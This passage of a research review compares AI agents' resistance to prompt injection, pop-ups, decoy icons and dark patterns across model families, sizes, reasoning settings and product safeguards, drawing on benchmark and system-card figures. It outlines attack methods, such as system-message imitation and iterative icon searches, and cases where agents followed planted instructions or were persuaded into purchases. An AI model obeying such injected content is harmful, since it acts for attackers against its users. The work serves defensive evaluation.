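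Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, compared with the roughly 43% expected if the successes were unrelated. The models therefore share weak points, which may lie in the page as much as in the wording, since 77 of the 80 successful attacks on GPT-5 used a button.

The competition provides better evidence of asymmetry, because participants wrote attacks for particular models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 of these that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that attacks that get past strong safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. One set of nearly identical attacks worked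 on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable model by a wide margin, but in the rerun its attack success rate was 45%, below Qwen3 VL at 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. Opus 4.5 still had the lowest rate, at 2.5%. The rerun somewhat exaggerates its lead because it reused attacks that had already worked on the tested models, and far fewer of these had worked on Opus than on the weaker models.

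### Where each model fails

Ying and colleagues tested nine models on 330 tasks each, for a total of 2,970 complete runs. Two of their six attacks come from the user and four from the page. Pop-ups succeeded against nearly every model, while ads' success rates varied widely. The table also includes the other two page attacks. One uses confusing visual elements, such as conflicting signals, and the other places instructions in interface text. The last column is the unweighted average for all four page attacks.

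| Model | Confusing elements | Injected text | Average of four page attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis | 50.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 30.0% | 20.2% | 33.4% |
| GLM-4.5V | 26.7% | 16.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 30.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | 30.0% | 36.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 46.7% | 61.7% |
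| Seed-1.5-VL | 43.3% | 43.3% | 67.5% |

These ASRs are calculated over tasks, with 30 tasks for each attack, so differences of less than about ten points in the average could be due to chance. Gemini was less resilient than GPT-5 and both Claude models in Ying and colleagues' results, although they describe it as comparatively resilient. Aguvis had the lowest average ASR but the highest for confusing elements, so a model with a low average can still be seriously vulnerable to one type of attack.

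The researchers also checked each run at three stages. GPT-4o judged whether the agent's first piece of reasoning went along with the attack, human experts looked for unsafe actions, and the website's logs showed whether the attacker had achieved their goal. The average rate for pop-ups and ads didn't fall between the first stage and the last, so agents that accepted a pop-up in their reasoning went on to do what the attacker wanted. GPT-5's rate for pop-ups was 96.7% at all three stages.

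Agents recovered more often from injected text, where the rate fell by 17 points on average. It fell from 40% to 16.7% for GLM-4.5V and from 53.3% to zero for Aguvis, though some of Aguvis's drop may have occurred because it couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. Ying and colleagues saw agents make a plan that followed the attack and then stop at a dangerous step. GPT-5 recovered mainly from harmful user requests, where its rate fell from 80% to 40%.

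Models can also fail for different reasons at the same stage. In one pop-up case, GPT-5 read the text correctly but reasoned that it should click, while UI-TARS-1.5 reacted to how prominent the box was. Training a model to distrust instructions might help GPT-5 in such a case but do little for UI-TARS-1.5.

### The newest models

The most recent comparison across companies, *FrontierBreach* by the security vendor PromptArmor, doesn't use web pages. It adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor bases the attacks on methods its researchers have found in use. The table compares earlier and later models from six developers, all at medium effort.

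| Developer | Earlier model | ASR over test cases | Later model | ASR over test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 38.6% | Muse Wonder | 15.2% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |

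Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 4.3%. The margins of error are 2.2 points for Carbon, 2.9 for Argon, 3.8 for Astra and 4.2 for each Claude model. Carbon's lead over the Claude models is therefore fairly clear, but the order of Argon, Astra and Fable 5.2 is not. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that attacks still work, though that would not obviously favour Google over Anthropic.

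The benchmark does not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2, and no comparable figures for them seem to be public. The closest web-page evidence is the test by Huang and colleagues, in which banners and ads never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Does the order of families hold?

Tests of models from 2025 partly agree on how Claude, GPT and Gemini rank. Gemini came last of the three in the competition, in TRAP and in the page attacks of Ying and colleagues. Claude came first in the competition and, by a small margin, in the page attacks, while GPT-5 came first in TRAP. GPT-5's lead in TRAP may have more to do with age than with family, since the Claude model tested was about six months older. Claude also did better in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one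 attempt and 63% after 100 for Opus 4.5, and up to 92% for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

The order then changed as new versions came out, so a family's record is a weak guide to its next model. On the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran, Gemini 3 Pro had an ASR of 16%, about a third of the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In PromptArmor's test, Gemini 4 is more resistant than both Claude and GPT. ASR fell by almost 26 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while the best current models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are less than eight points apart. Kimi's ASR, however, rose by almost 19 points between versions.

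The choice of attacks can also favour one family. In the competition, GPT and Claude models were especially susceptible to text that imitated the formatting of system messages, while other methods that ranked lower overall were among the most effective against open models. In TRAP, appeals to authority worked best on DeepSeek-R1, and appeals to what other people do were among the most effective on GPT-5. A test with many appeals to authority would make DeepSeek-R1 look even worse.

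### What could explain a family effect

General ability explains little of the difference. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on that test, but Gemini's ASR was almost twice as high. The researchers infer from these results that a model's family and training matter more than its ability, but they did not vary the training to test this.

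Training against injections is the most likely cause of these differences. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of automatically generated injections to teach it to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's request. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) without much effect on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the ASR for indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

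That is an eighteenfold improvement, but the training and the test both used GPT-Red. In PromptArmor's test, GPT-6 Astra's ASR was only about four times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The benefit seems to carry over only partly to unfamiliar attacks, though the two models also differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR in the competition, even though Google had described its training against injections months earlier. Meta's SecAlign-70B, trained specifically to resist injections, was among the open models that generally did worse than Claude and GPT. How well the training covers the attacks a model later faces matters more than whether a company trains against injections.

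Models from one company probably learn from much of the same data, so they may have similar strengths and weaknesses, which could make their results more alike. The competition could add to this effect, because Gray Swan gave participating developers the successful attacks on their own models and on open ones. A developer that trained its models on these attacks might improve them more on Gray Swan's next benchmark than against other attackers. The new scenarios in each round reduce this risk, and there is no public evidence that such training has affected the results.

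Apparent differences between model families can come from the providers' safeguards rather than the models themselves. In Anthropic's browser tests, improved safeguards lowered the share of encountered attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. That change was larger than the gap between the four Claude models without safeguards, which was under six points. Outside testers often can't see these safeguards, and the companies' own reports are hard to compare. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they include different injection tests. Anthropic reported Gray Swan's tests and its own browser scenarios for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI used an internal test of connected apps for GPT-5.5.

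## Model size, specialised training and reasoning

Most developers offer a model family in several sizes, so people who have chosen a family still have to pick between a small, cheap model and a large one. Size means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and "7B" in a model's name means seven billion parameters. Two hypotheses predict opposite effects of size on security. The recognition hypothesis is that larger models understand the user's task better, so they notice more often when part of a page is unrelated to it. The compliance hypothesis is that larger models are better at reading a page and following the instructions on it, including an attacker's.

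Both could be true at once. An attack that needs the agent to do something succeeds only if the model takes in the attack, doesn't reject it and manages to carry it out:

ASR = r × (1 − d) × c

Here r is the chance that the model takes in the attack, d is the chance that it then rejects it, and c is the chance that it completes the attacker's action if it tries. The recognition hypothesis concerns d, and the compliance hypothesis concerns r and c. A small model with r = 0.6, d = 0.1 and c = 0.5 would have an ASR of 27%. A large model with r = 0.95, d = 0.4 and c = 0.95 would be four times as likely to reject an attack it has taken in, but its ASR would be 54%. If training then raised the large model's d to 0.95, its ASR would fall below 5%.

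### Harmless icons in the wrong place

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether decoy icons could draw a model's click away from the correct button. A language model received a screenshot, the user's instruction and the position of the correct button, and proposed up to three icons to add. Software fetched the closest matches from a large collection of real icons and rejected any that covered the button or looked too much like it. The model under test then chose where to click. The attack ran for up to five rounds, with three proposals in each. The most distracting image from each round became the starting point for the next, so icons accumulated. The attack succeeded if the model missed the correct button on any try.

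The researchers searched separately for icons that misled UI-TARS-1.5-7B and icons that misled GUI-Owl-7B. They tested 19 models on both sets, and the two sets usually gave results within two points of each other. As a baseline, they placed random icons at random positions that didn't overlap the button.

To avoid counting ordinary errors as successful attacks, the study used only the 885 screenshots on which both UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B had originally clicked correctly. For each model, it also excluded the screenshots that model got wrong before any icons were added. This rule is sensible, but it means each model was tested on a slightly different set. Qwen3-VL-2B kept about 90% of the screenshots and Qwen3-VL-32B about 97%. The excluded screenshots were probably harder, so the rule slightly favours small models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 11%, and even random icons made it miss 82% of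 those, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of decoys.

The table covers the model families with more than one size. It shows the share of eligible screenshots on which the model missed, averaged over the two sets of icons. The figure for random icons is in brackets. All families except Qwen3-VL had extra training in operating screens.

| Family | 2B | 4B | 7B or 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
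| Qwen3-VL | 38.4% (13.9%) | 31.4% (8.1%) | 32.3% (8.4%) | 25.3% (5.5%) |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 42.0% (21.9%) | 35.4% (10.1%) | 28.9% (7.6%) | 29.3% (8.1%) |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 35.7% (17.0%) | – | 31.9% (8.9%) | – |
| EvoCUA | – | – | 40.0% (17.3%) | 38.1% (13.8%) |
| GUI-Owl | – | – | 51.3% (23.4%) | 48.3% (14.2%) |
| OpenCUA | – | – | 51.7% (23.4%) | 57.7% (29.3%) |

The fall in Qwen3-VL's misses supports the recognition hypothesis. Yang and colleagues conclude that size broadly helps general models but doesn't reliably help specialised ones. OpenCUA is their clearest example of a specialised model. They suggest that heavy training on screens teaches a model to rely on local cues, such as an icon's shape, which a decoy can imitate.

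Their figures support only part of this. They say the trend is reversed in GUI-Owl-1.5, but its misses fell by 13 points between 2B and 8B and then levelled off. Elsewhere in the paper, they say this family follows Qwen3-VL's pattern. Of the five specialised families, only OpenCUA clearly got worse with size. The specialised families do seem to gain little beyond 8B. From 7B or 8B to 32B, misses fell by seven points in Qwen3-VL but only three in GUI-Owl and two in EvoCUA, and changes that small could be due to chance.

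The larger OpenCUA model seems to click less accurately on any cluttered screen, without being any easier to lure. Its misses also rose by six points between 7B and 32B when the icons were random, so the carefully chosen icons added about 28 points at both sizes. About two-thirds of Qwen3-VL's improvement between 2B and 32B also appears with random icons. This subtraction is rough, because the researchers matched the two tests only approximately, using 15 random icons to represent five rounds. But random icons seldom attracted clicks themselves. After a first miss, fewer than 1% of later clicks by the two models examined landed on a random icon, compared with 15% to 23% for the chosen icons.

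### The effect of specialised training

GUI-Owl-1.5, UI-Venus-1.5 and EvoCUA all started from the general model Qwen3-VL, so comparing them with it allows a closer look at specialised training. At 8B, GUI-Owl-1.5 missed slightly less often than Qwen3-VL, UI-Venus-1.5 missed about as often, and EvoCUA's miss rate was eight points higher. At 32B, GUI-Owl-1.5 was four points worse than Qwen3-VL and EvoCUA was 13 points worse. EvoCUA-32B still led the open models on OSWorld's desktop tasks, so skill at long tasks doesn't guarantee resistance to decoys.

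The gap is even wider among three 7B models built on Qwen2.5-VL. UI-TARS-1.5 missed on 33.7% of its screenshots, GUI-Owl on 51.3% and OpenCUA on 51.7%. Changing the model size within a family never made a difference as large as the 18 points between UI-TARS-1.5 and OpenCUA. Training may not explain the whole gap, since each family had its own prompt, and GUI-Owl and OpenCUA wrote out reasoning before clicking while UI-TARS did not.

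Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only closed model, had the lowest rate of the 19 models, at 22.1%. These rates overstate what an advertiser could achieve, because the attacker knew the user's instruction and the position of the correct button, and could put icons almost anywhere around it. The icons also did nothing when clicked, so the attacker gained nothing from a wrong click.

### Dark patterns and larger models

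Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026), in *DECEPTICON*, found the opposite trend with dark patterns, page designs that steer people towards what a site's owner wants. Their test has 700 tasks and six kinds of pattern:

- sneaking, such as an extra item already in the basket
- urgency, such as a false countdown
- misdirection, such as a confusingly worded checkbox
- social proof, such as a claim that many people are viewing a product
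- obstruction, such as a cancellation page that is hard to get through
- forced action, such as an apparent need to create an account

Gemini models generated the websites and patterns for 600 of the tasks, and people discarded almost 70% of the candidates. The other 100 used archived copies of real sites. An agent could always avoid the pattern and still complete its task. A pattern counted as successful if the agent reached the outcome the designer wanted, whether or not it also did what the user asked.

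| Agent | Pattern succeeded, generated sites | Pattern succeeded, real sites | User's task completed, generated sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, common scaffold | 78.5% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, common scaffold | 75.6% | 68.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, common scaffold | 74.0% | 66.8% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5, common scaffold | 70.8% | 69.9% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Magnitude | 68.3% | 67.5% | 20.8% |
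| o3 in Browser Use | 59.6% | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% | 81.0% |

The 200 people used the same pages and were not warned about the patterns. On versions of the generated sites without the patterns, every agent completed at least 98.7% of tasks and none ended up with the outcome the designer wanted, so the patterns caused the failures. The paper's headline figure of over 70% applies to the four models in the common scaffold on generated sites. On real sites, only GPT-4o exceeded 70%.

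GPT-5 was almost eight points less susceptible than GPT-4o, and the two Gemini models were too close to separate, so these results don't show that more capable models are more susceptible. The evidence that they are comes from two further experiments. One compared four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and the other varied the amount of reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3, measured for Gemini in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The last column below is the smallest possible share of runs in which the agent neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern. It is 100% minus the other two figures, or zero where they add up to more than 100%.

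| Model and setting | Pattern succeeded | Task completed | Neither, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.8% | 11.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 11.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 72.6% | 23.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.7% | 38.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 256 tokens | 38.5% | 16.4% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 2,048 tokens | 57.7% | 38.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 16,384 tokens | 71.2% | 26.9% | 1.9% |
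| o3, low effort | 67.2% | 41.8% | 0% |
| o3, medium effort | 68.0% | 38.5% | 0% |
| o3, high effort | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0% |

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. Among the Qwen models, vulnerability rises by about 30 percentage points between 3B and 72B, with almost all of the increase below 32B. This calculation uses the 43.8% shown for the smallest model in the paper's table and chart, although its text gives 38.5%.

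### Unable to fall for it

The last column suggests that the 3B model may have fallen for the pattern less often because it was less capable. In at least 44.5% of its runs, it neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern, and an agent that can't operate a shop can't buy the wrong product there. If we count only the runs in which the agent did at least one of the two, the pattern succeeded in at least 79% for the 3B model and at least 74% for the 72B model. Because these are minimum figures, we can't use them to rank the models, but they provide no clear evidence that the larger one is easier to manipulate.

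Cuvin and colleagues also tested six other open models and recorded how often each failed outright. The last column divides the pattern's success rate by the share of runs that did not fail.

| Model | Pattern succeeded | Failed outright | Pattern succeeded, excluding outright failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 23.3% | 70.0% | 78% |
| ERNIE 4.5 VL 28B | 46.7% | 40.0% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 65.0% | 15.0% | 76% |
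| GLM-4.5V | 65.0% | 10.0% | 72% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 45.8% | 32.2% | 68% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.3% | 65.0% | 67% |

The raw rates differ by up to 42 points, but the adjusted rates differ by only 11. The percentages imply about 60 tasks per model, so even the 11-point gap could be due to chance. UI-TARS looked unusually resistant to dark patterns mainly because it got so little done.

A second benchmark also includes a model that looks safer partly because it completed few tasks. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) ran 200 tasks on pages with deceptive elements. UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell for the deception in 23.5% of tasks, almost 12 times the 2% rate of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, but it completed 43.5% of the tasks, compared with only 6.5% for Qwen. Among tasks that ended in either success or deception, the deceived share was about 24% for Qwen and 35% for UI-TARS.

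### When more reasoning hurts

The model's limited ability may also explain why dark patterns rarely worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 256 tokens of reasoning, since it completed few tasks. But their success rate rose by 13.5 points between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens while the share of completed tasks fell by 11.6 points, so ability can't explain that increase.

An example from Cuvin and colleagues shows how more reasoning can make an agent more vulnerable. The user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular model before it sold out. With 256 tokens for reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different product. With 16,384 tokens, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it, reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of quality and bought the advertised product. Both runs would have passed a test that counted only clicks on the pop-up.

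More reasoning made little difference to o3, whose rate rose by three points from low to high effort. The paper labels this as an increase in its chart but says in the text that the rate did not increase.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning in a larger experiment with mostly newer models. They created 3,600 agents using a flagship and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent chose six products in a simulated grocery shop, with reasoning either off or set to high. Some agents found a product already selected, others saw a message appealing to social influence, and a control group saw neither.

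Both nudges changed what agents bought. On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the preselected product, mainly in the flagship models, and strengthened the effect of social influence, mainly in the smaller models. Longer reasoning gives an agent more chance to question a default, but also to treat other shoppers' choices as evidence.

### Does the kind of attack explain the difference?

One way to reconcile the two main studies is to separate attacks by how they work. Visually confusing attacks, such as decoy icons, exploit poor perception, so larger models should resist them better. Persuasive attacks give the model a reason to act, and a model that reads and reasons well may take more notice of that reason. Resistance to explicit instructions should depend mainly on whether the model has learned in training to ignore orders found in a page.

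*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen3 with distracting material in the input and found that larger models were generally less affected, although the 14B and 32B models had nearly identical results. In *DECEPTICON*, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o against tricks the agent had to notice, with lower failure rates for sneaking (62.5% against 81.3%) and misdirection (50.9% against 65.6%). For urgency and social proof, which try to persuade the agent, the differences were within the margin of error.

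But persuasion doesn't always work better on more capable models. In the TRAP benchmark, whose attacks used principles of persuasion, GPT-5 completed the most tasks and had the lowest attack success rate. And in the grocery experiment, reasoning increased the effect of social influence mainly in the smaller models.

Results are most mixed for explicit instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found that small models followed real-world injections most often, but *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger models were usually more vulnerable when ranking documents. Vulnerability rose steadily with size in Gemma 3 but irregularly in Qwen3, whose smallest model (0.6B) had an attack success rate of 99.9% in one setting.

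In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested explicit instructions on agents that use a command line instead of a browser. They planted the instructions in files and other material the agents would encounter during their tasks. The table compares models from four families, and both the ASR and the completion rate are calculated over runs under attack.

| Smaller and larger model | ASR, smaller | ASR, larger | Tasks completed, smaller | Tasks completed, larger |
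|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 22.0% | 13.8% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 18.7% | 13.8% | 47.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 20.9% | 25.7% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 | 8.4% | 26.3% | 63.3% | 94.3% |

The larger Llama and Gemma models followed fewer injections even though they completed more tasks, which is good evidence for the recognition hypothesis. The two Qwen models completed the same number of tasks, so greater ability doesn't explain the larger one's higher ASR. GPT-5 fits the compliance hypothesis best, because Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated planted instructions as requirements of the task and carried them out alongside the user's request. But GPT-5.4, a newer model that completed almost as many tasks, had an ASR of only 12.6%, so a highly capable model isn't necessarily a highly compliant one. GPT-6.1 Sol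 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also show this, since no banner or ad succeeded against them in the ANGLER tests.

The kind of attack therefore only partly explains the results, and the scoring probably matters as much. The icon test counts any missed click as a successful attack, so mistakes raise a model's rate even after the eligibility rule has removed the worst cases. In *DECEPTICON*, the pattern succeeds only if the agent does something, so mistakes lower the rate. A larger model that is more skilled can therefore look safer in the icon test and more vulnerable in *DECEPTICON*, even if its judgement is the same.

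### Size rarely changes alone

The small and large models in a comparison usually differ in other ways too. *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, is an extreme example. Llama 3.3 70B followed the injection in every run, while the smaller Llama 3 8B never followed a direct order to drop its instructions. The researchers caution that they tested only one model of each size and that the models also differed in family, safety training and the company running them. The result shows that a large model can be less robust than a small one, but not that size is the cause.

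Differences in model age often complicate comparisons by size. In *INFUSE*, Qwen3-4B had an ASR of 10.4%, far below both Qwen2.5 models, but it belongs to a newer generation. The two Llama models in the table come from different releases. The two Google models in the grocery experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, differ in version as well as size. Developers also don't usually publish the sizes of closed models. In Gray Swan's competition, for instance, Dziemian and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 resisted best, followed by Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so this is at most an ordering by product tier.

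Practical limits can also distort these comparisons. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports an ASR of 47.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.5% for the 14B version, but the 14B model ran with compressed weights to fit on one graphics card. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 27.1%, about 20 points lower than the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B, with similar accuracy on clean prompts. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. Large models generally cost more per step, so a shared budget tends to stop them sooner.

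### What a clean test of size needs

A clean test of model size would use one model family in at least four sizes, all with the same training data, safety training and numerical precision. Two sizes can show a difference, but more are needed to show where the benefit levels off. The scaffold, page view, step limit and reasoning setting would also have to stay the same. The Qwen2.5-VL experiment in *DECEPTICON* comes close. Its four sizes share their initial training data, but their later training may have differed.

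A comparison of model sizes should use tasks that every size can complete on clean pages. In the icon study, this would mean keeping only the screenshots that all four Qwen3-VL models got right. The results should list separately how often each model completed the task, how often the attack succeeded and how often neither happened. The same models should be tested on decoys, explicit instructions and persuasion, since a trend found with one type of attack may not hold for the others. Testing a second model family would show whether the trend is specific to one developer's training.

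To isolate the effect of specialised training, testers need to compare the same model before and after that training, using the same prompt. For reasoning, they need to test one model at several reasoning settings and measure its success rate without attacks at each. The most informative experiment would train models of every size both with and without examples of injections, to show whether larger models learn more from them. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for web agents.

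## Safeguards, settings and products

Most people use a model inside a product, where other software checks what the model reads and does, and the developer chooses settings such as thinking mode. These checks and settings can change the attack success rate more than switching models does.

### From the page to the click

Suppose again that an agent is booking a flight and the airline's page has a malicious pop-up. In a well-protected product, the attack must get past the model and up to four layers of protection.

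| Layer | Where it acts | What it does to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Site permissions, which limit where the agent may go | Before a page opens, including the page behind a pop-up | Stop some attacks after the click, so a count of clicks misses the benefit |
| Probes, classifiers that look for injected instructions | Between the page and the model | Warn the model or steer it, so its own judgement is only partly tested |
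| Action classifier | Between the model and the browser | Makes an attack fail even though it deceived the model |
| User confirmation | Just before a sensitive action | Makes the result depend on how the testers answer |

Anthropic runs its probes on all untrusted content that enters the model's context window. The probes are designed to detect hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive page elements. When they detect an attack, the software adjusts Claude's behaviour, so the result still depends partly on the model. Anthropic's "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Other companies build similar layers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines hardened system prompts with a filter called Prompt Shields and with "spotlighting", which isolates untrusted input.

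The combined effect of probes and an action classifier is roughly

ASR(product) = ASR(model) × q₁ × q₂

Here q₁ is the share of otherwise successful attacks that get past the probes, and q₂ is the share of the remaining harmful actions that the action classifier lets through. If a model has an ASR of 30% and each layer misses one attack in ten, the product has an ASR of 0.3%. If q₁ and q₂ were the same for every model, safeguards would shrink the gaps between models but keep their order. In practice, both rates vary a good deal, so the order can change.

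### The browser test in Claude Cowork

Anthropic's browser test for the Opus 5 system card used 129 environments, none of which had appeared in training, and attacked each one ten times. The attacks reached the model through screenshots or page text, and a program checked whether they had succeeded. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack, so a model could not appear robust just because it never encountered one.

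| Model | Thinking | ASR over attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, of 129 | ASR over attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 1.01% | 7 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 3.70% | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 4.30% | 15 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | On | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
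| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.8% | 60 | 0.08% |

Opus 5's attack success rate with thinking was four times Sonnet 5's, but attackers broke through in almost the same number of scenarios. Sonnet 5 failed 12 times across nine scenarios. Attacks worked more reliably against Opus 5, which failed about 48 times across 11 scenarios, or in more than four in ten attempts per scenario on average. A customer worried about a single determined attacker would see little difference between the two models.

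Auto mode stopped all but two of the 9,030 attempts in the table, though zero successes in 1,290 attempts is still compatible with a low but nonzero success rate. The two ASR columns leave out Cowork without auto mode, a setup that customers use. Cowork always runs the probes, so the risk in that setup is somewhere between the columns, but the table doesn't show where. It also doesn't show how much of auto mode's success is due to the action classifier.

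The table also gives no clean success rate (the share of tasks completed when there is no attack) with auto mode on, so readers can't tell how much the protection interferes with legitimate tasks. A classifier that blocked every action would also score 0%, and the detector that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues trained on pop-ups stopped every attack partly by flagging legitimate notices.

It is easy to credit results like these to the model alone when they also depend on safeguards. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, credits Opus 5 with the zero failures, but Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios without safeguards, and the older Mythos 5 also had zero failures with auto mode. The article also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

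### Old and improved safeguards

Safeguards also differ greatly in quality. In November 2025, Anthropic tested four models in its Chrome extension under three conditions: no safeguards, the safeguards from the extension's first preview, and an improved set. An automated attacker tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only attacks that the model encountered.

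| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |

The old safeguards lowered the two Sonnet models' rates by about three points and the other two models' rates by less than one. The improved set cut every model's rate by at least 80%. A buyer who knows only that a product "has safeguards" therefore can't tell whether they add almost no protection or a great deal.

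Haiku 4.5 resisted attacks better than both Sonnets without safeguards, but slightly worse than both with either set of safeguards. Haiku clearly lost its lead, though its small deficits could be due to chance, given 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per figure. With safeguards, all four models were within one point of each other.

These rates can't be compared with those from July 2026. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 and had an attack success rate almost four times as high, but professional red-teamers attacked it in different environments.

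### The same models on other surfaces

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also covers coding and computer use, where the model operates a desktop through its graphical interface. Both tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rates below are for thinking mode without safeguards.

| Model | Browser, 129 scenarios | Coding, 40 scenarios | Computer use, 14 scenarios |
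|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0.31% | 2.25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0.56% | 0.54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0.45% | 0.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% |

Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser and in coding, but its attack success rate was four times as high in computer use. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding, but its attack success rate in the browser was eight times as high. A company that chose Mythos 5 over Opus 5 for a web agent because of its coding results would have picked the much more vulnerable model.

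The computer-use ranking depends on only a few scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one scenario, and those on Sonnet 5 came from four. The tests also used different attackers. People wrote the browser attacks, while Shade practised on earlier models before the coding test and optimised its computer-use attacks directly against the test cases. The three columns therefore show that a model's rank can change between tests, but the surface may not be the only cause.

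Graphical interfaces have also been a weak point in other tests. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate in the graphical interface was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would fit 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. On one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, most of the newer Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness is in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

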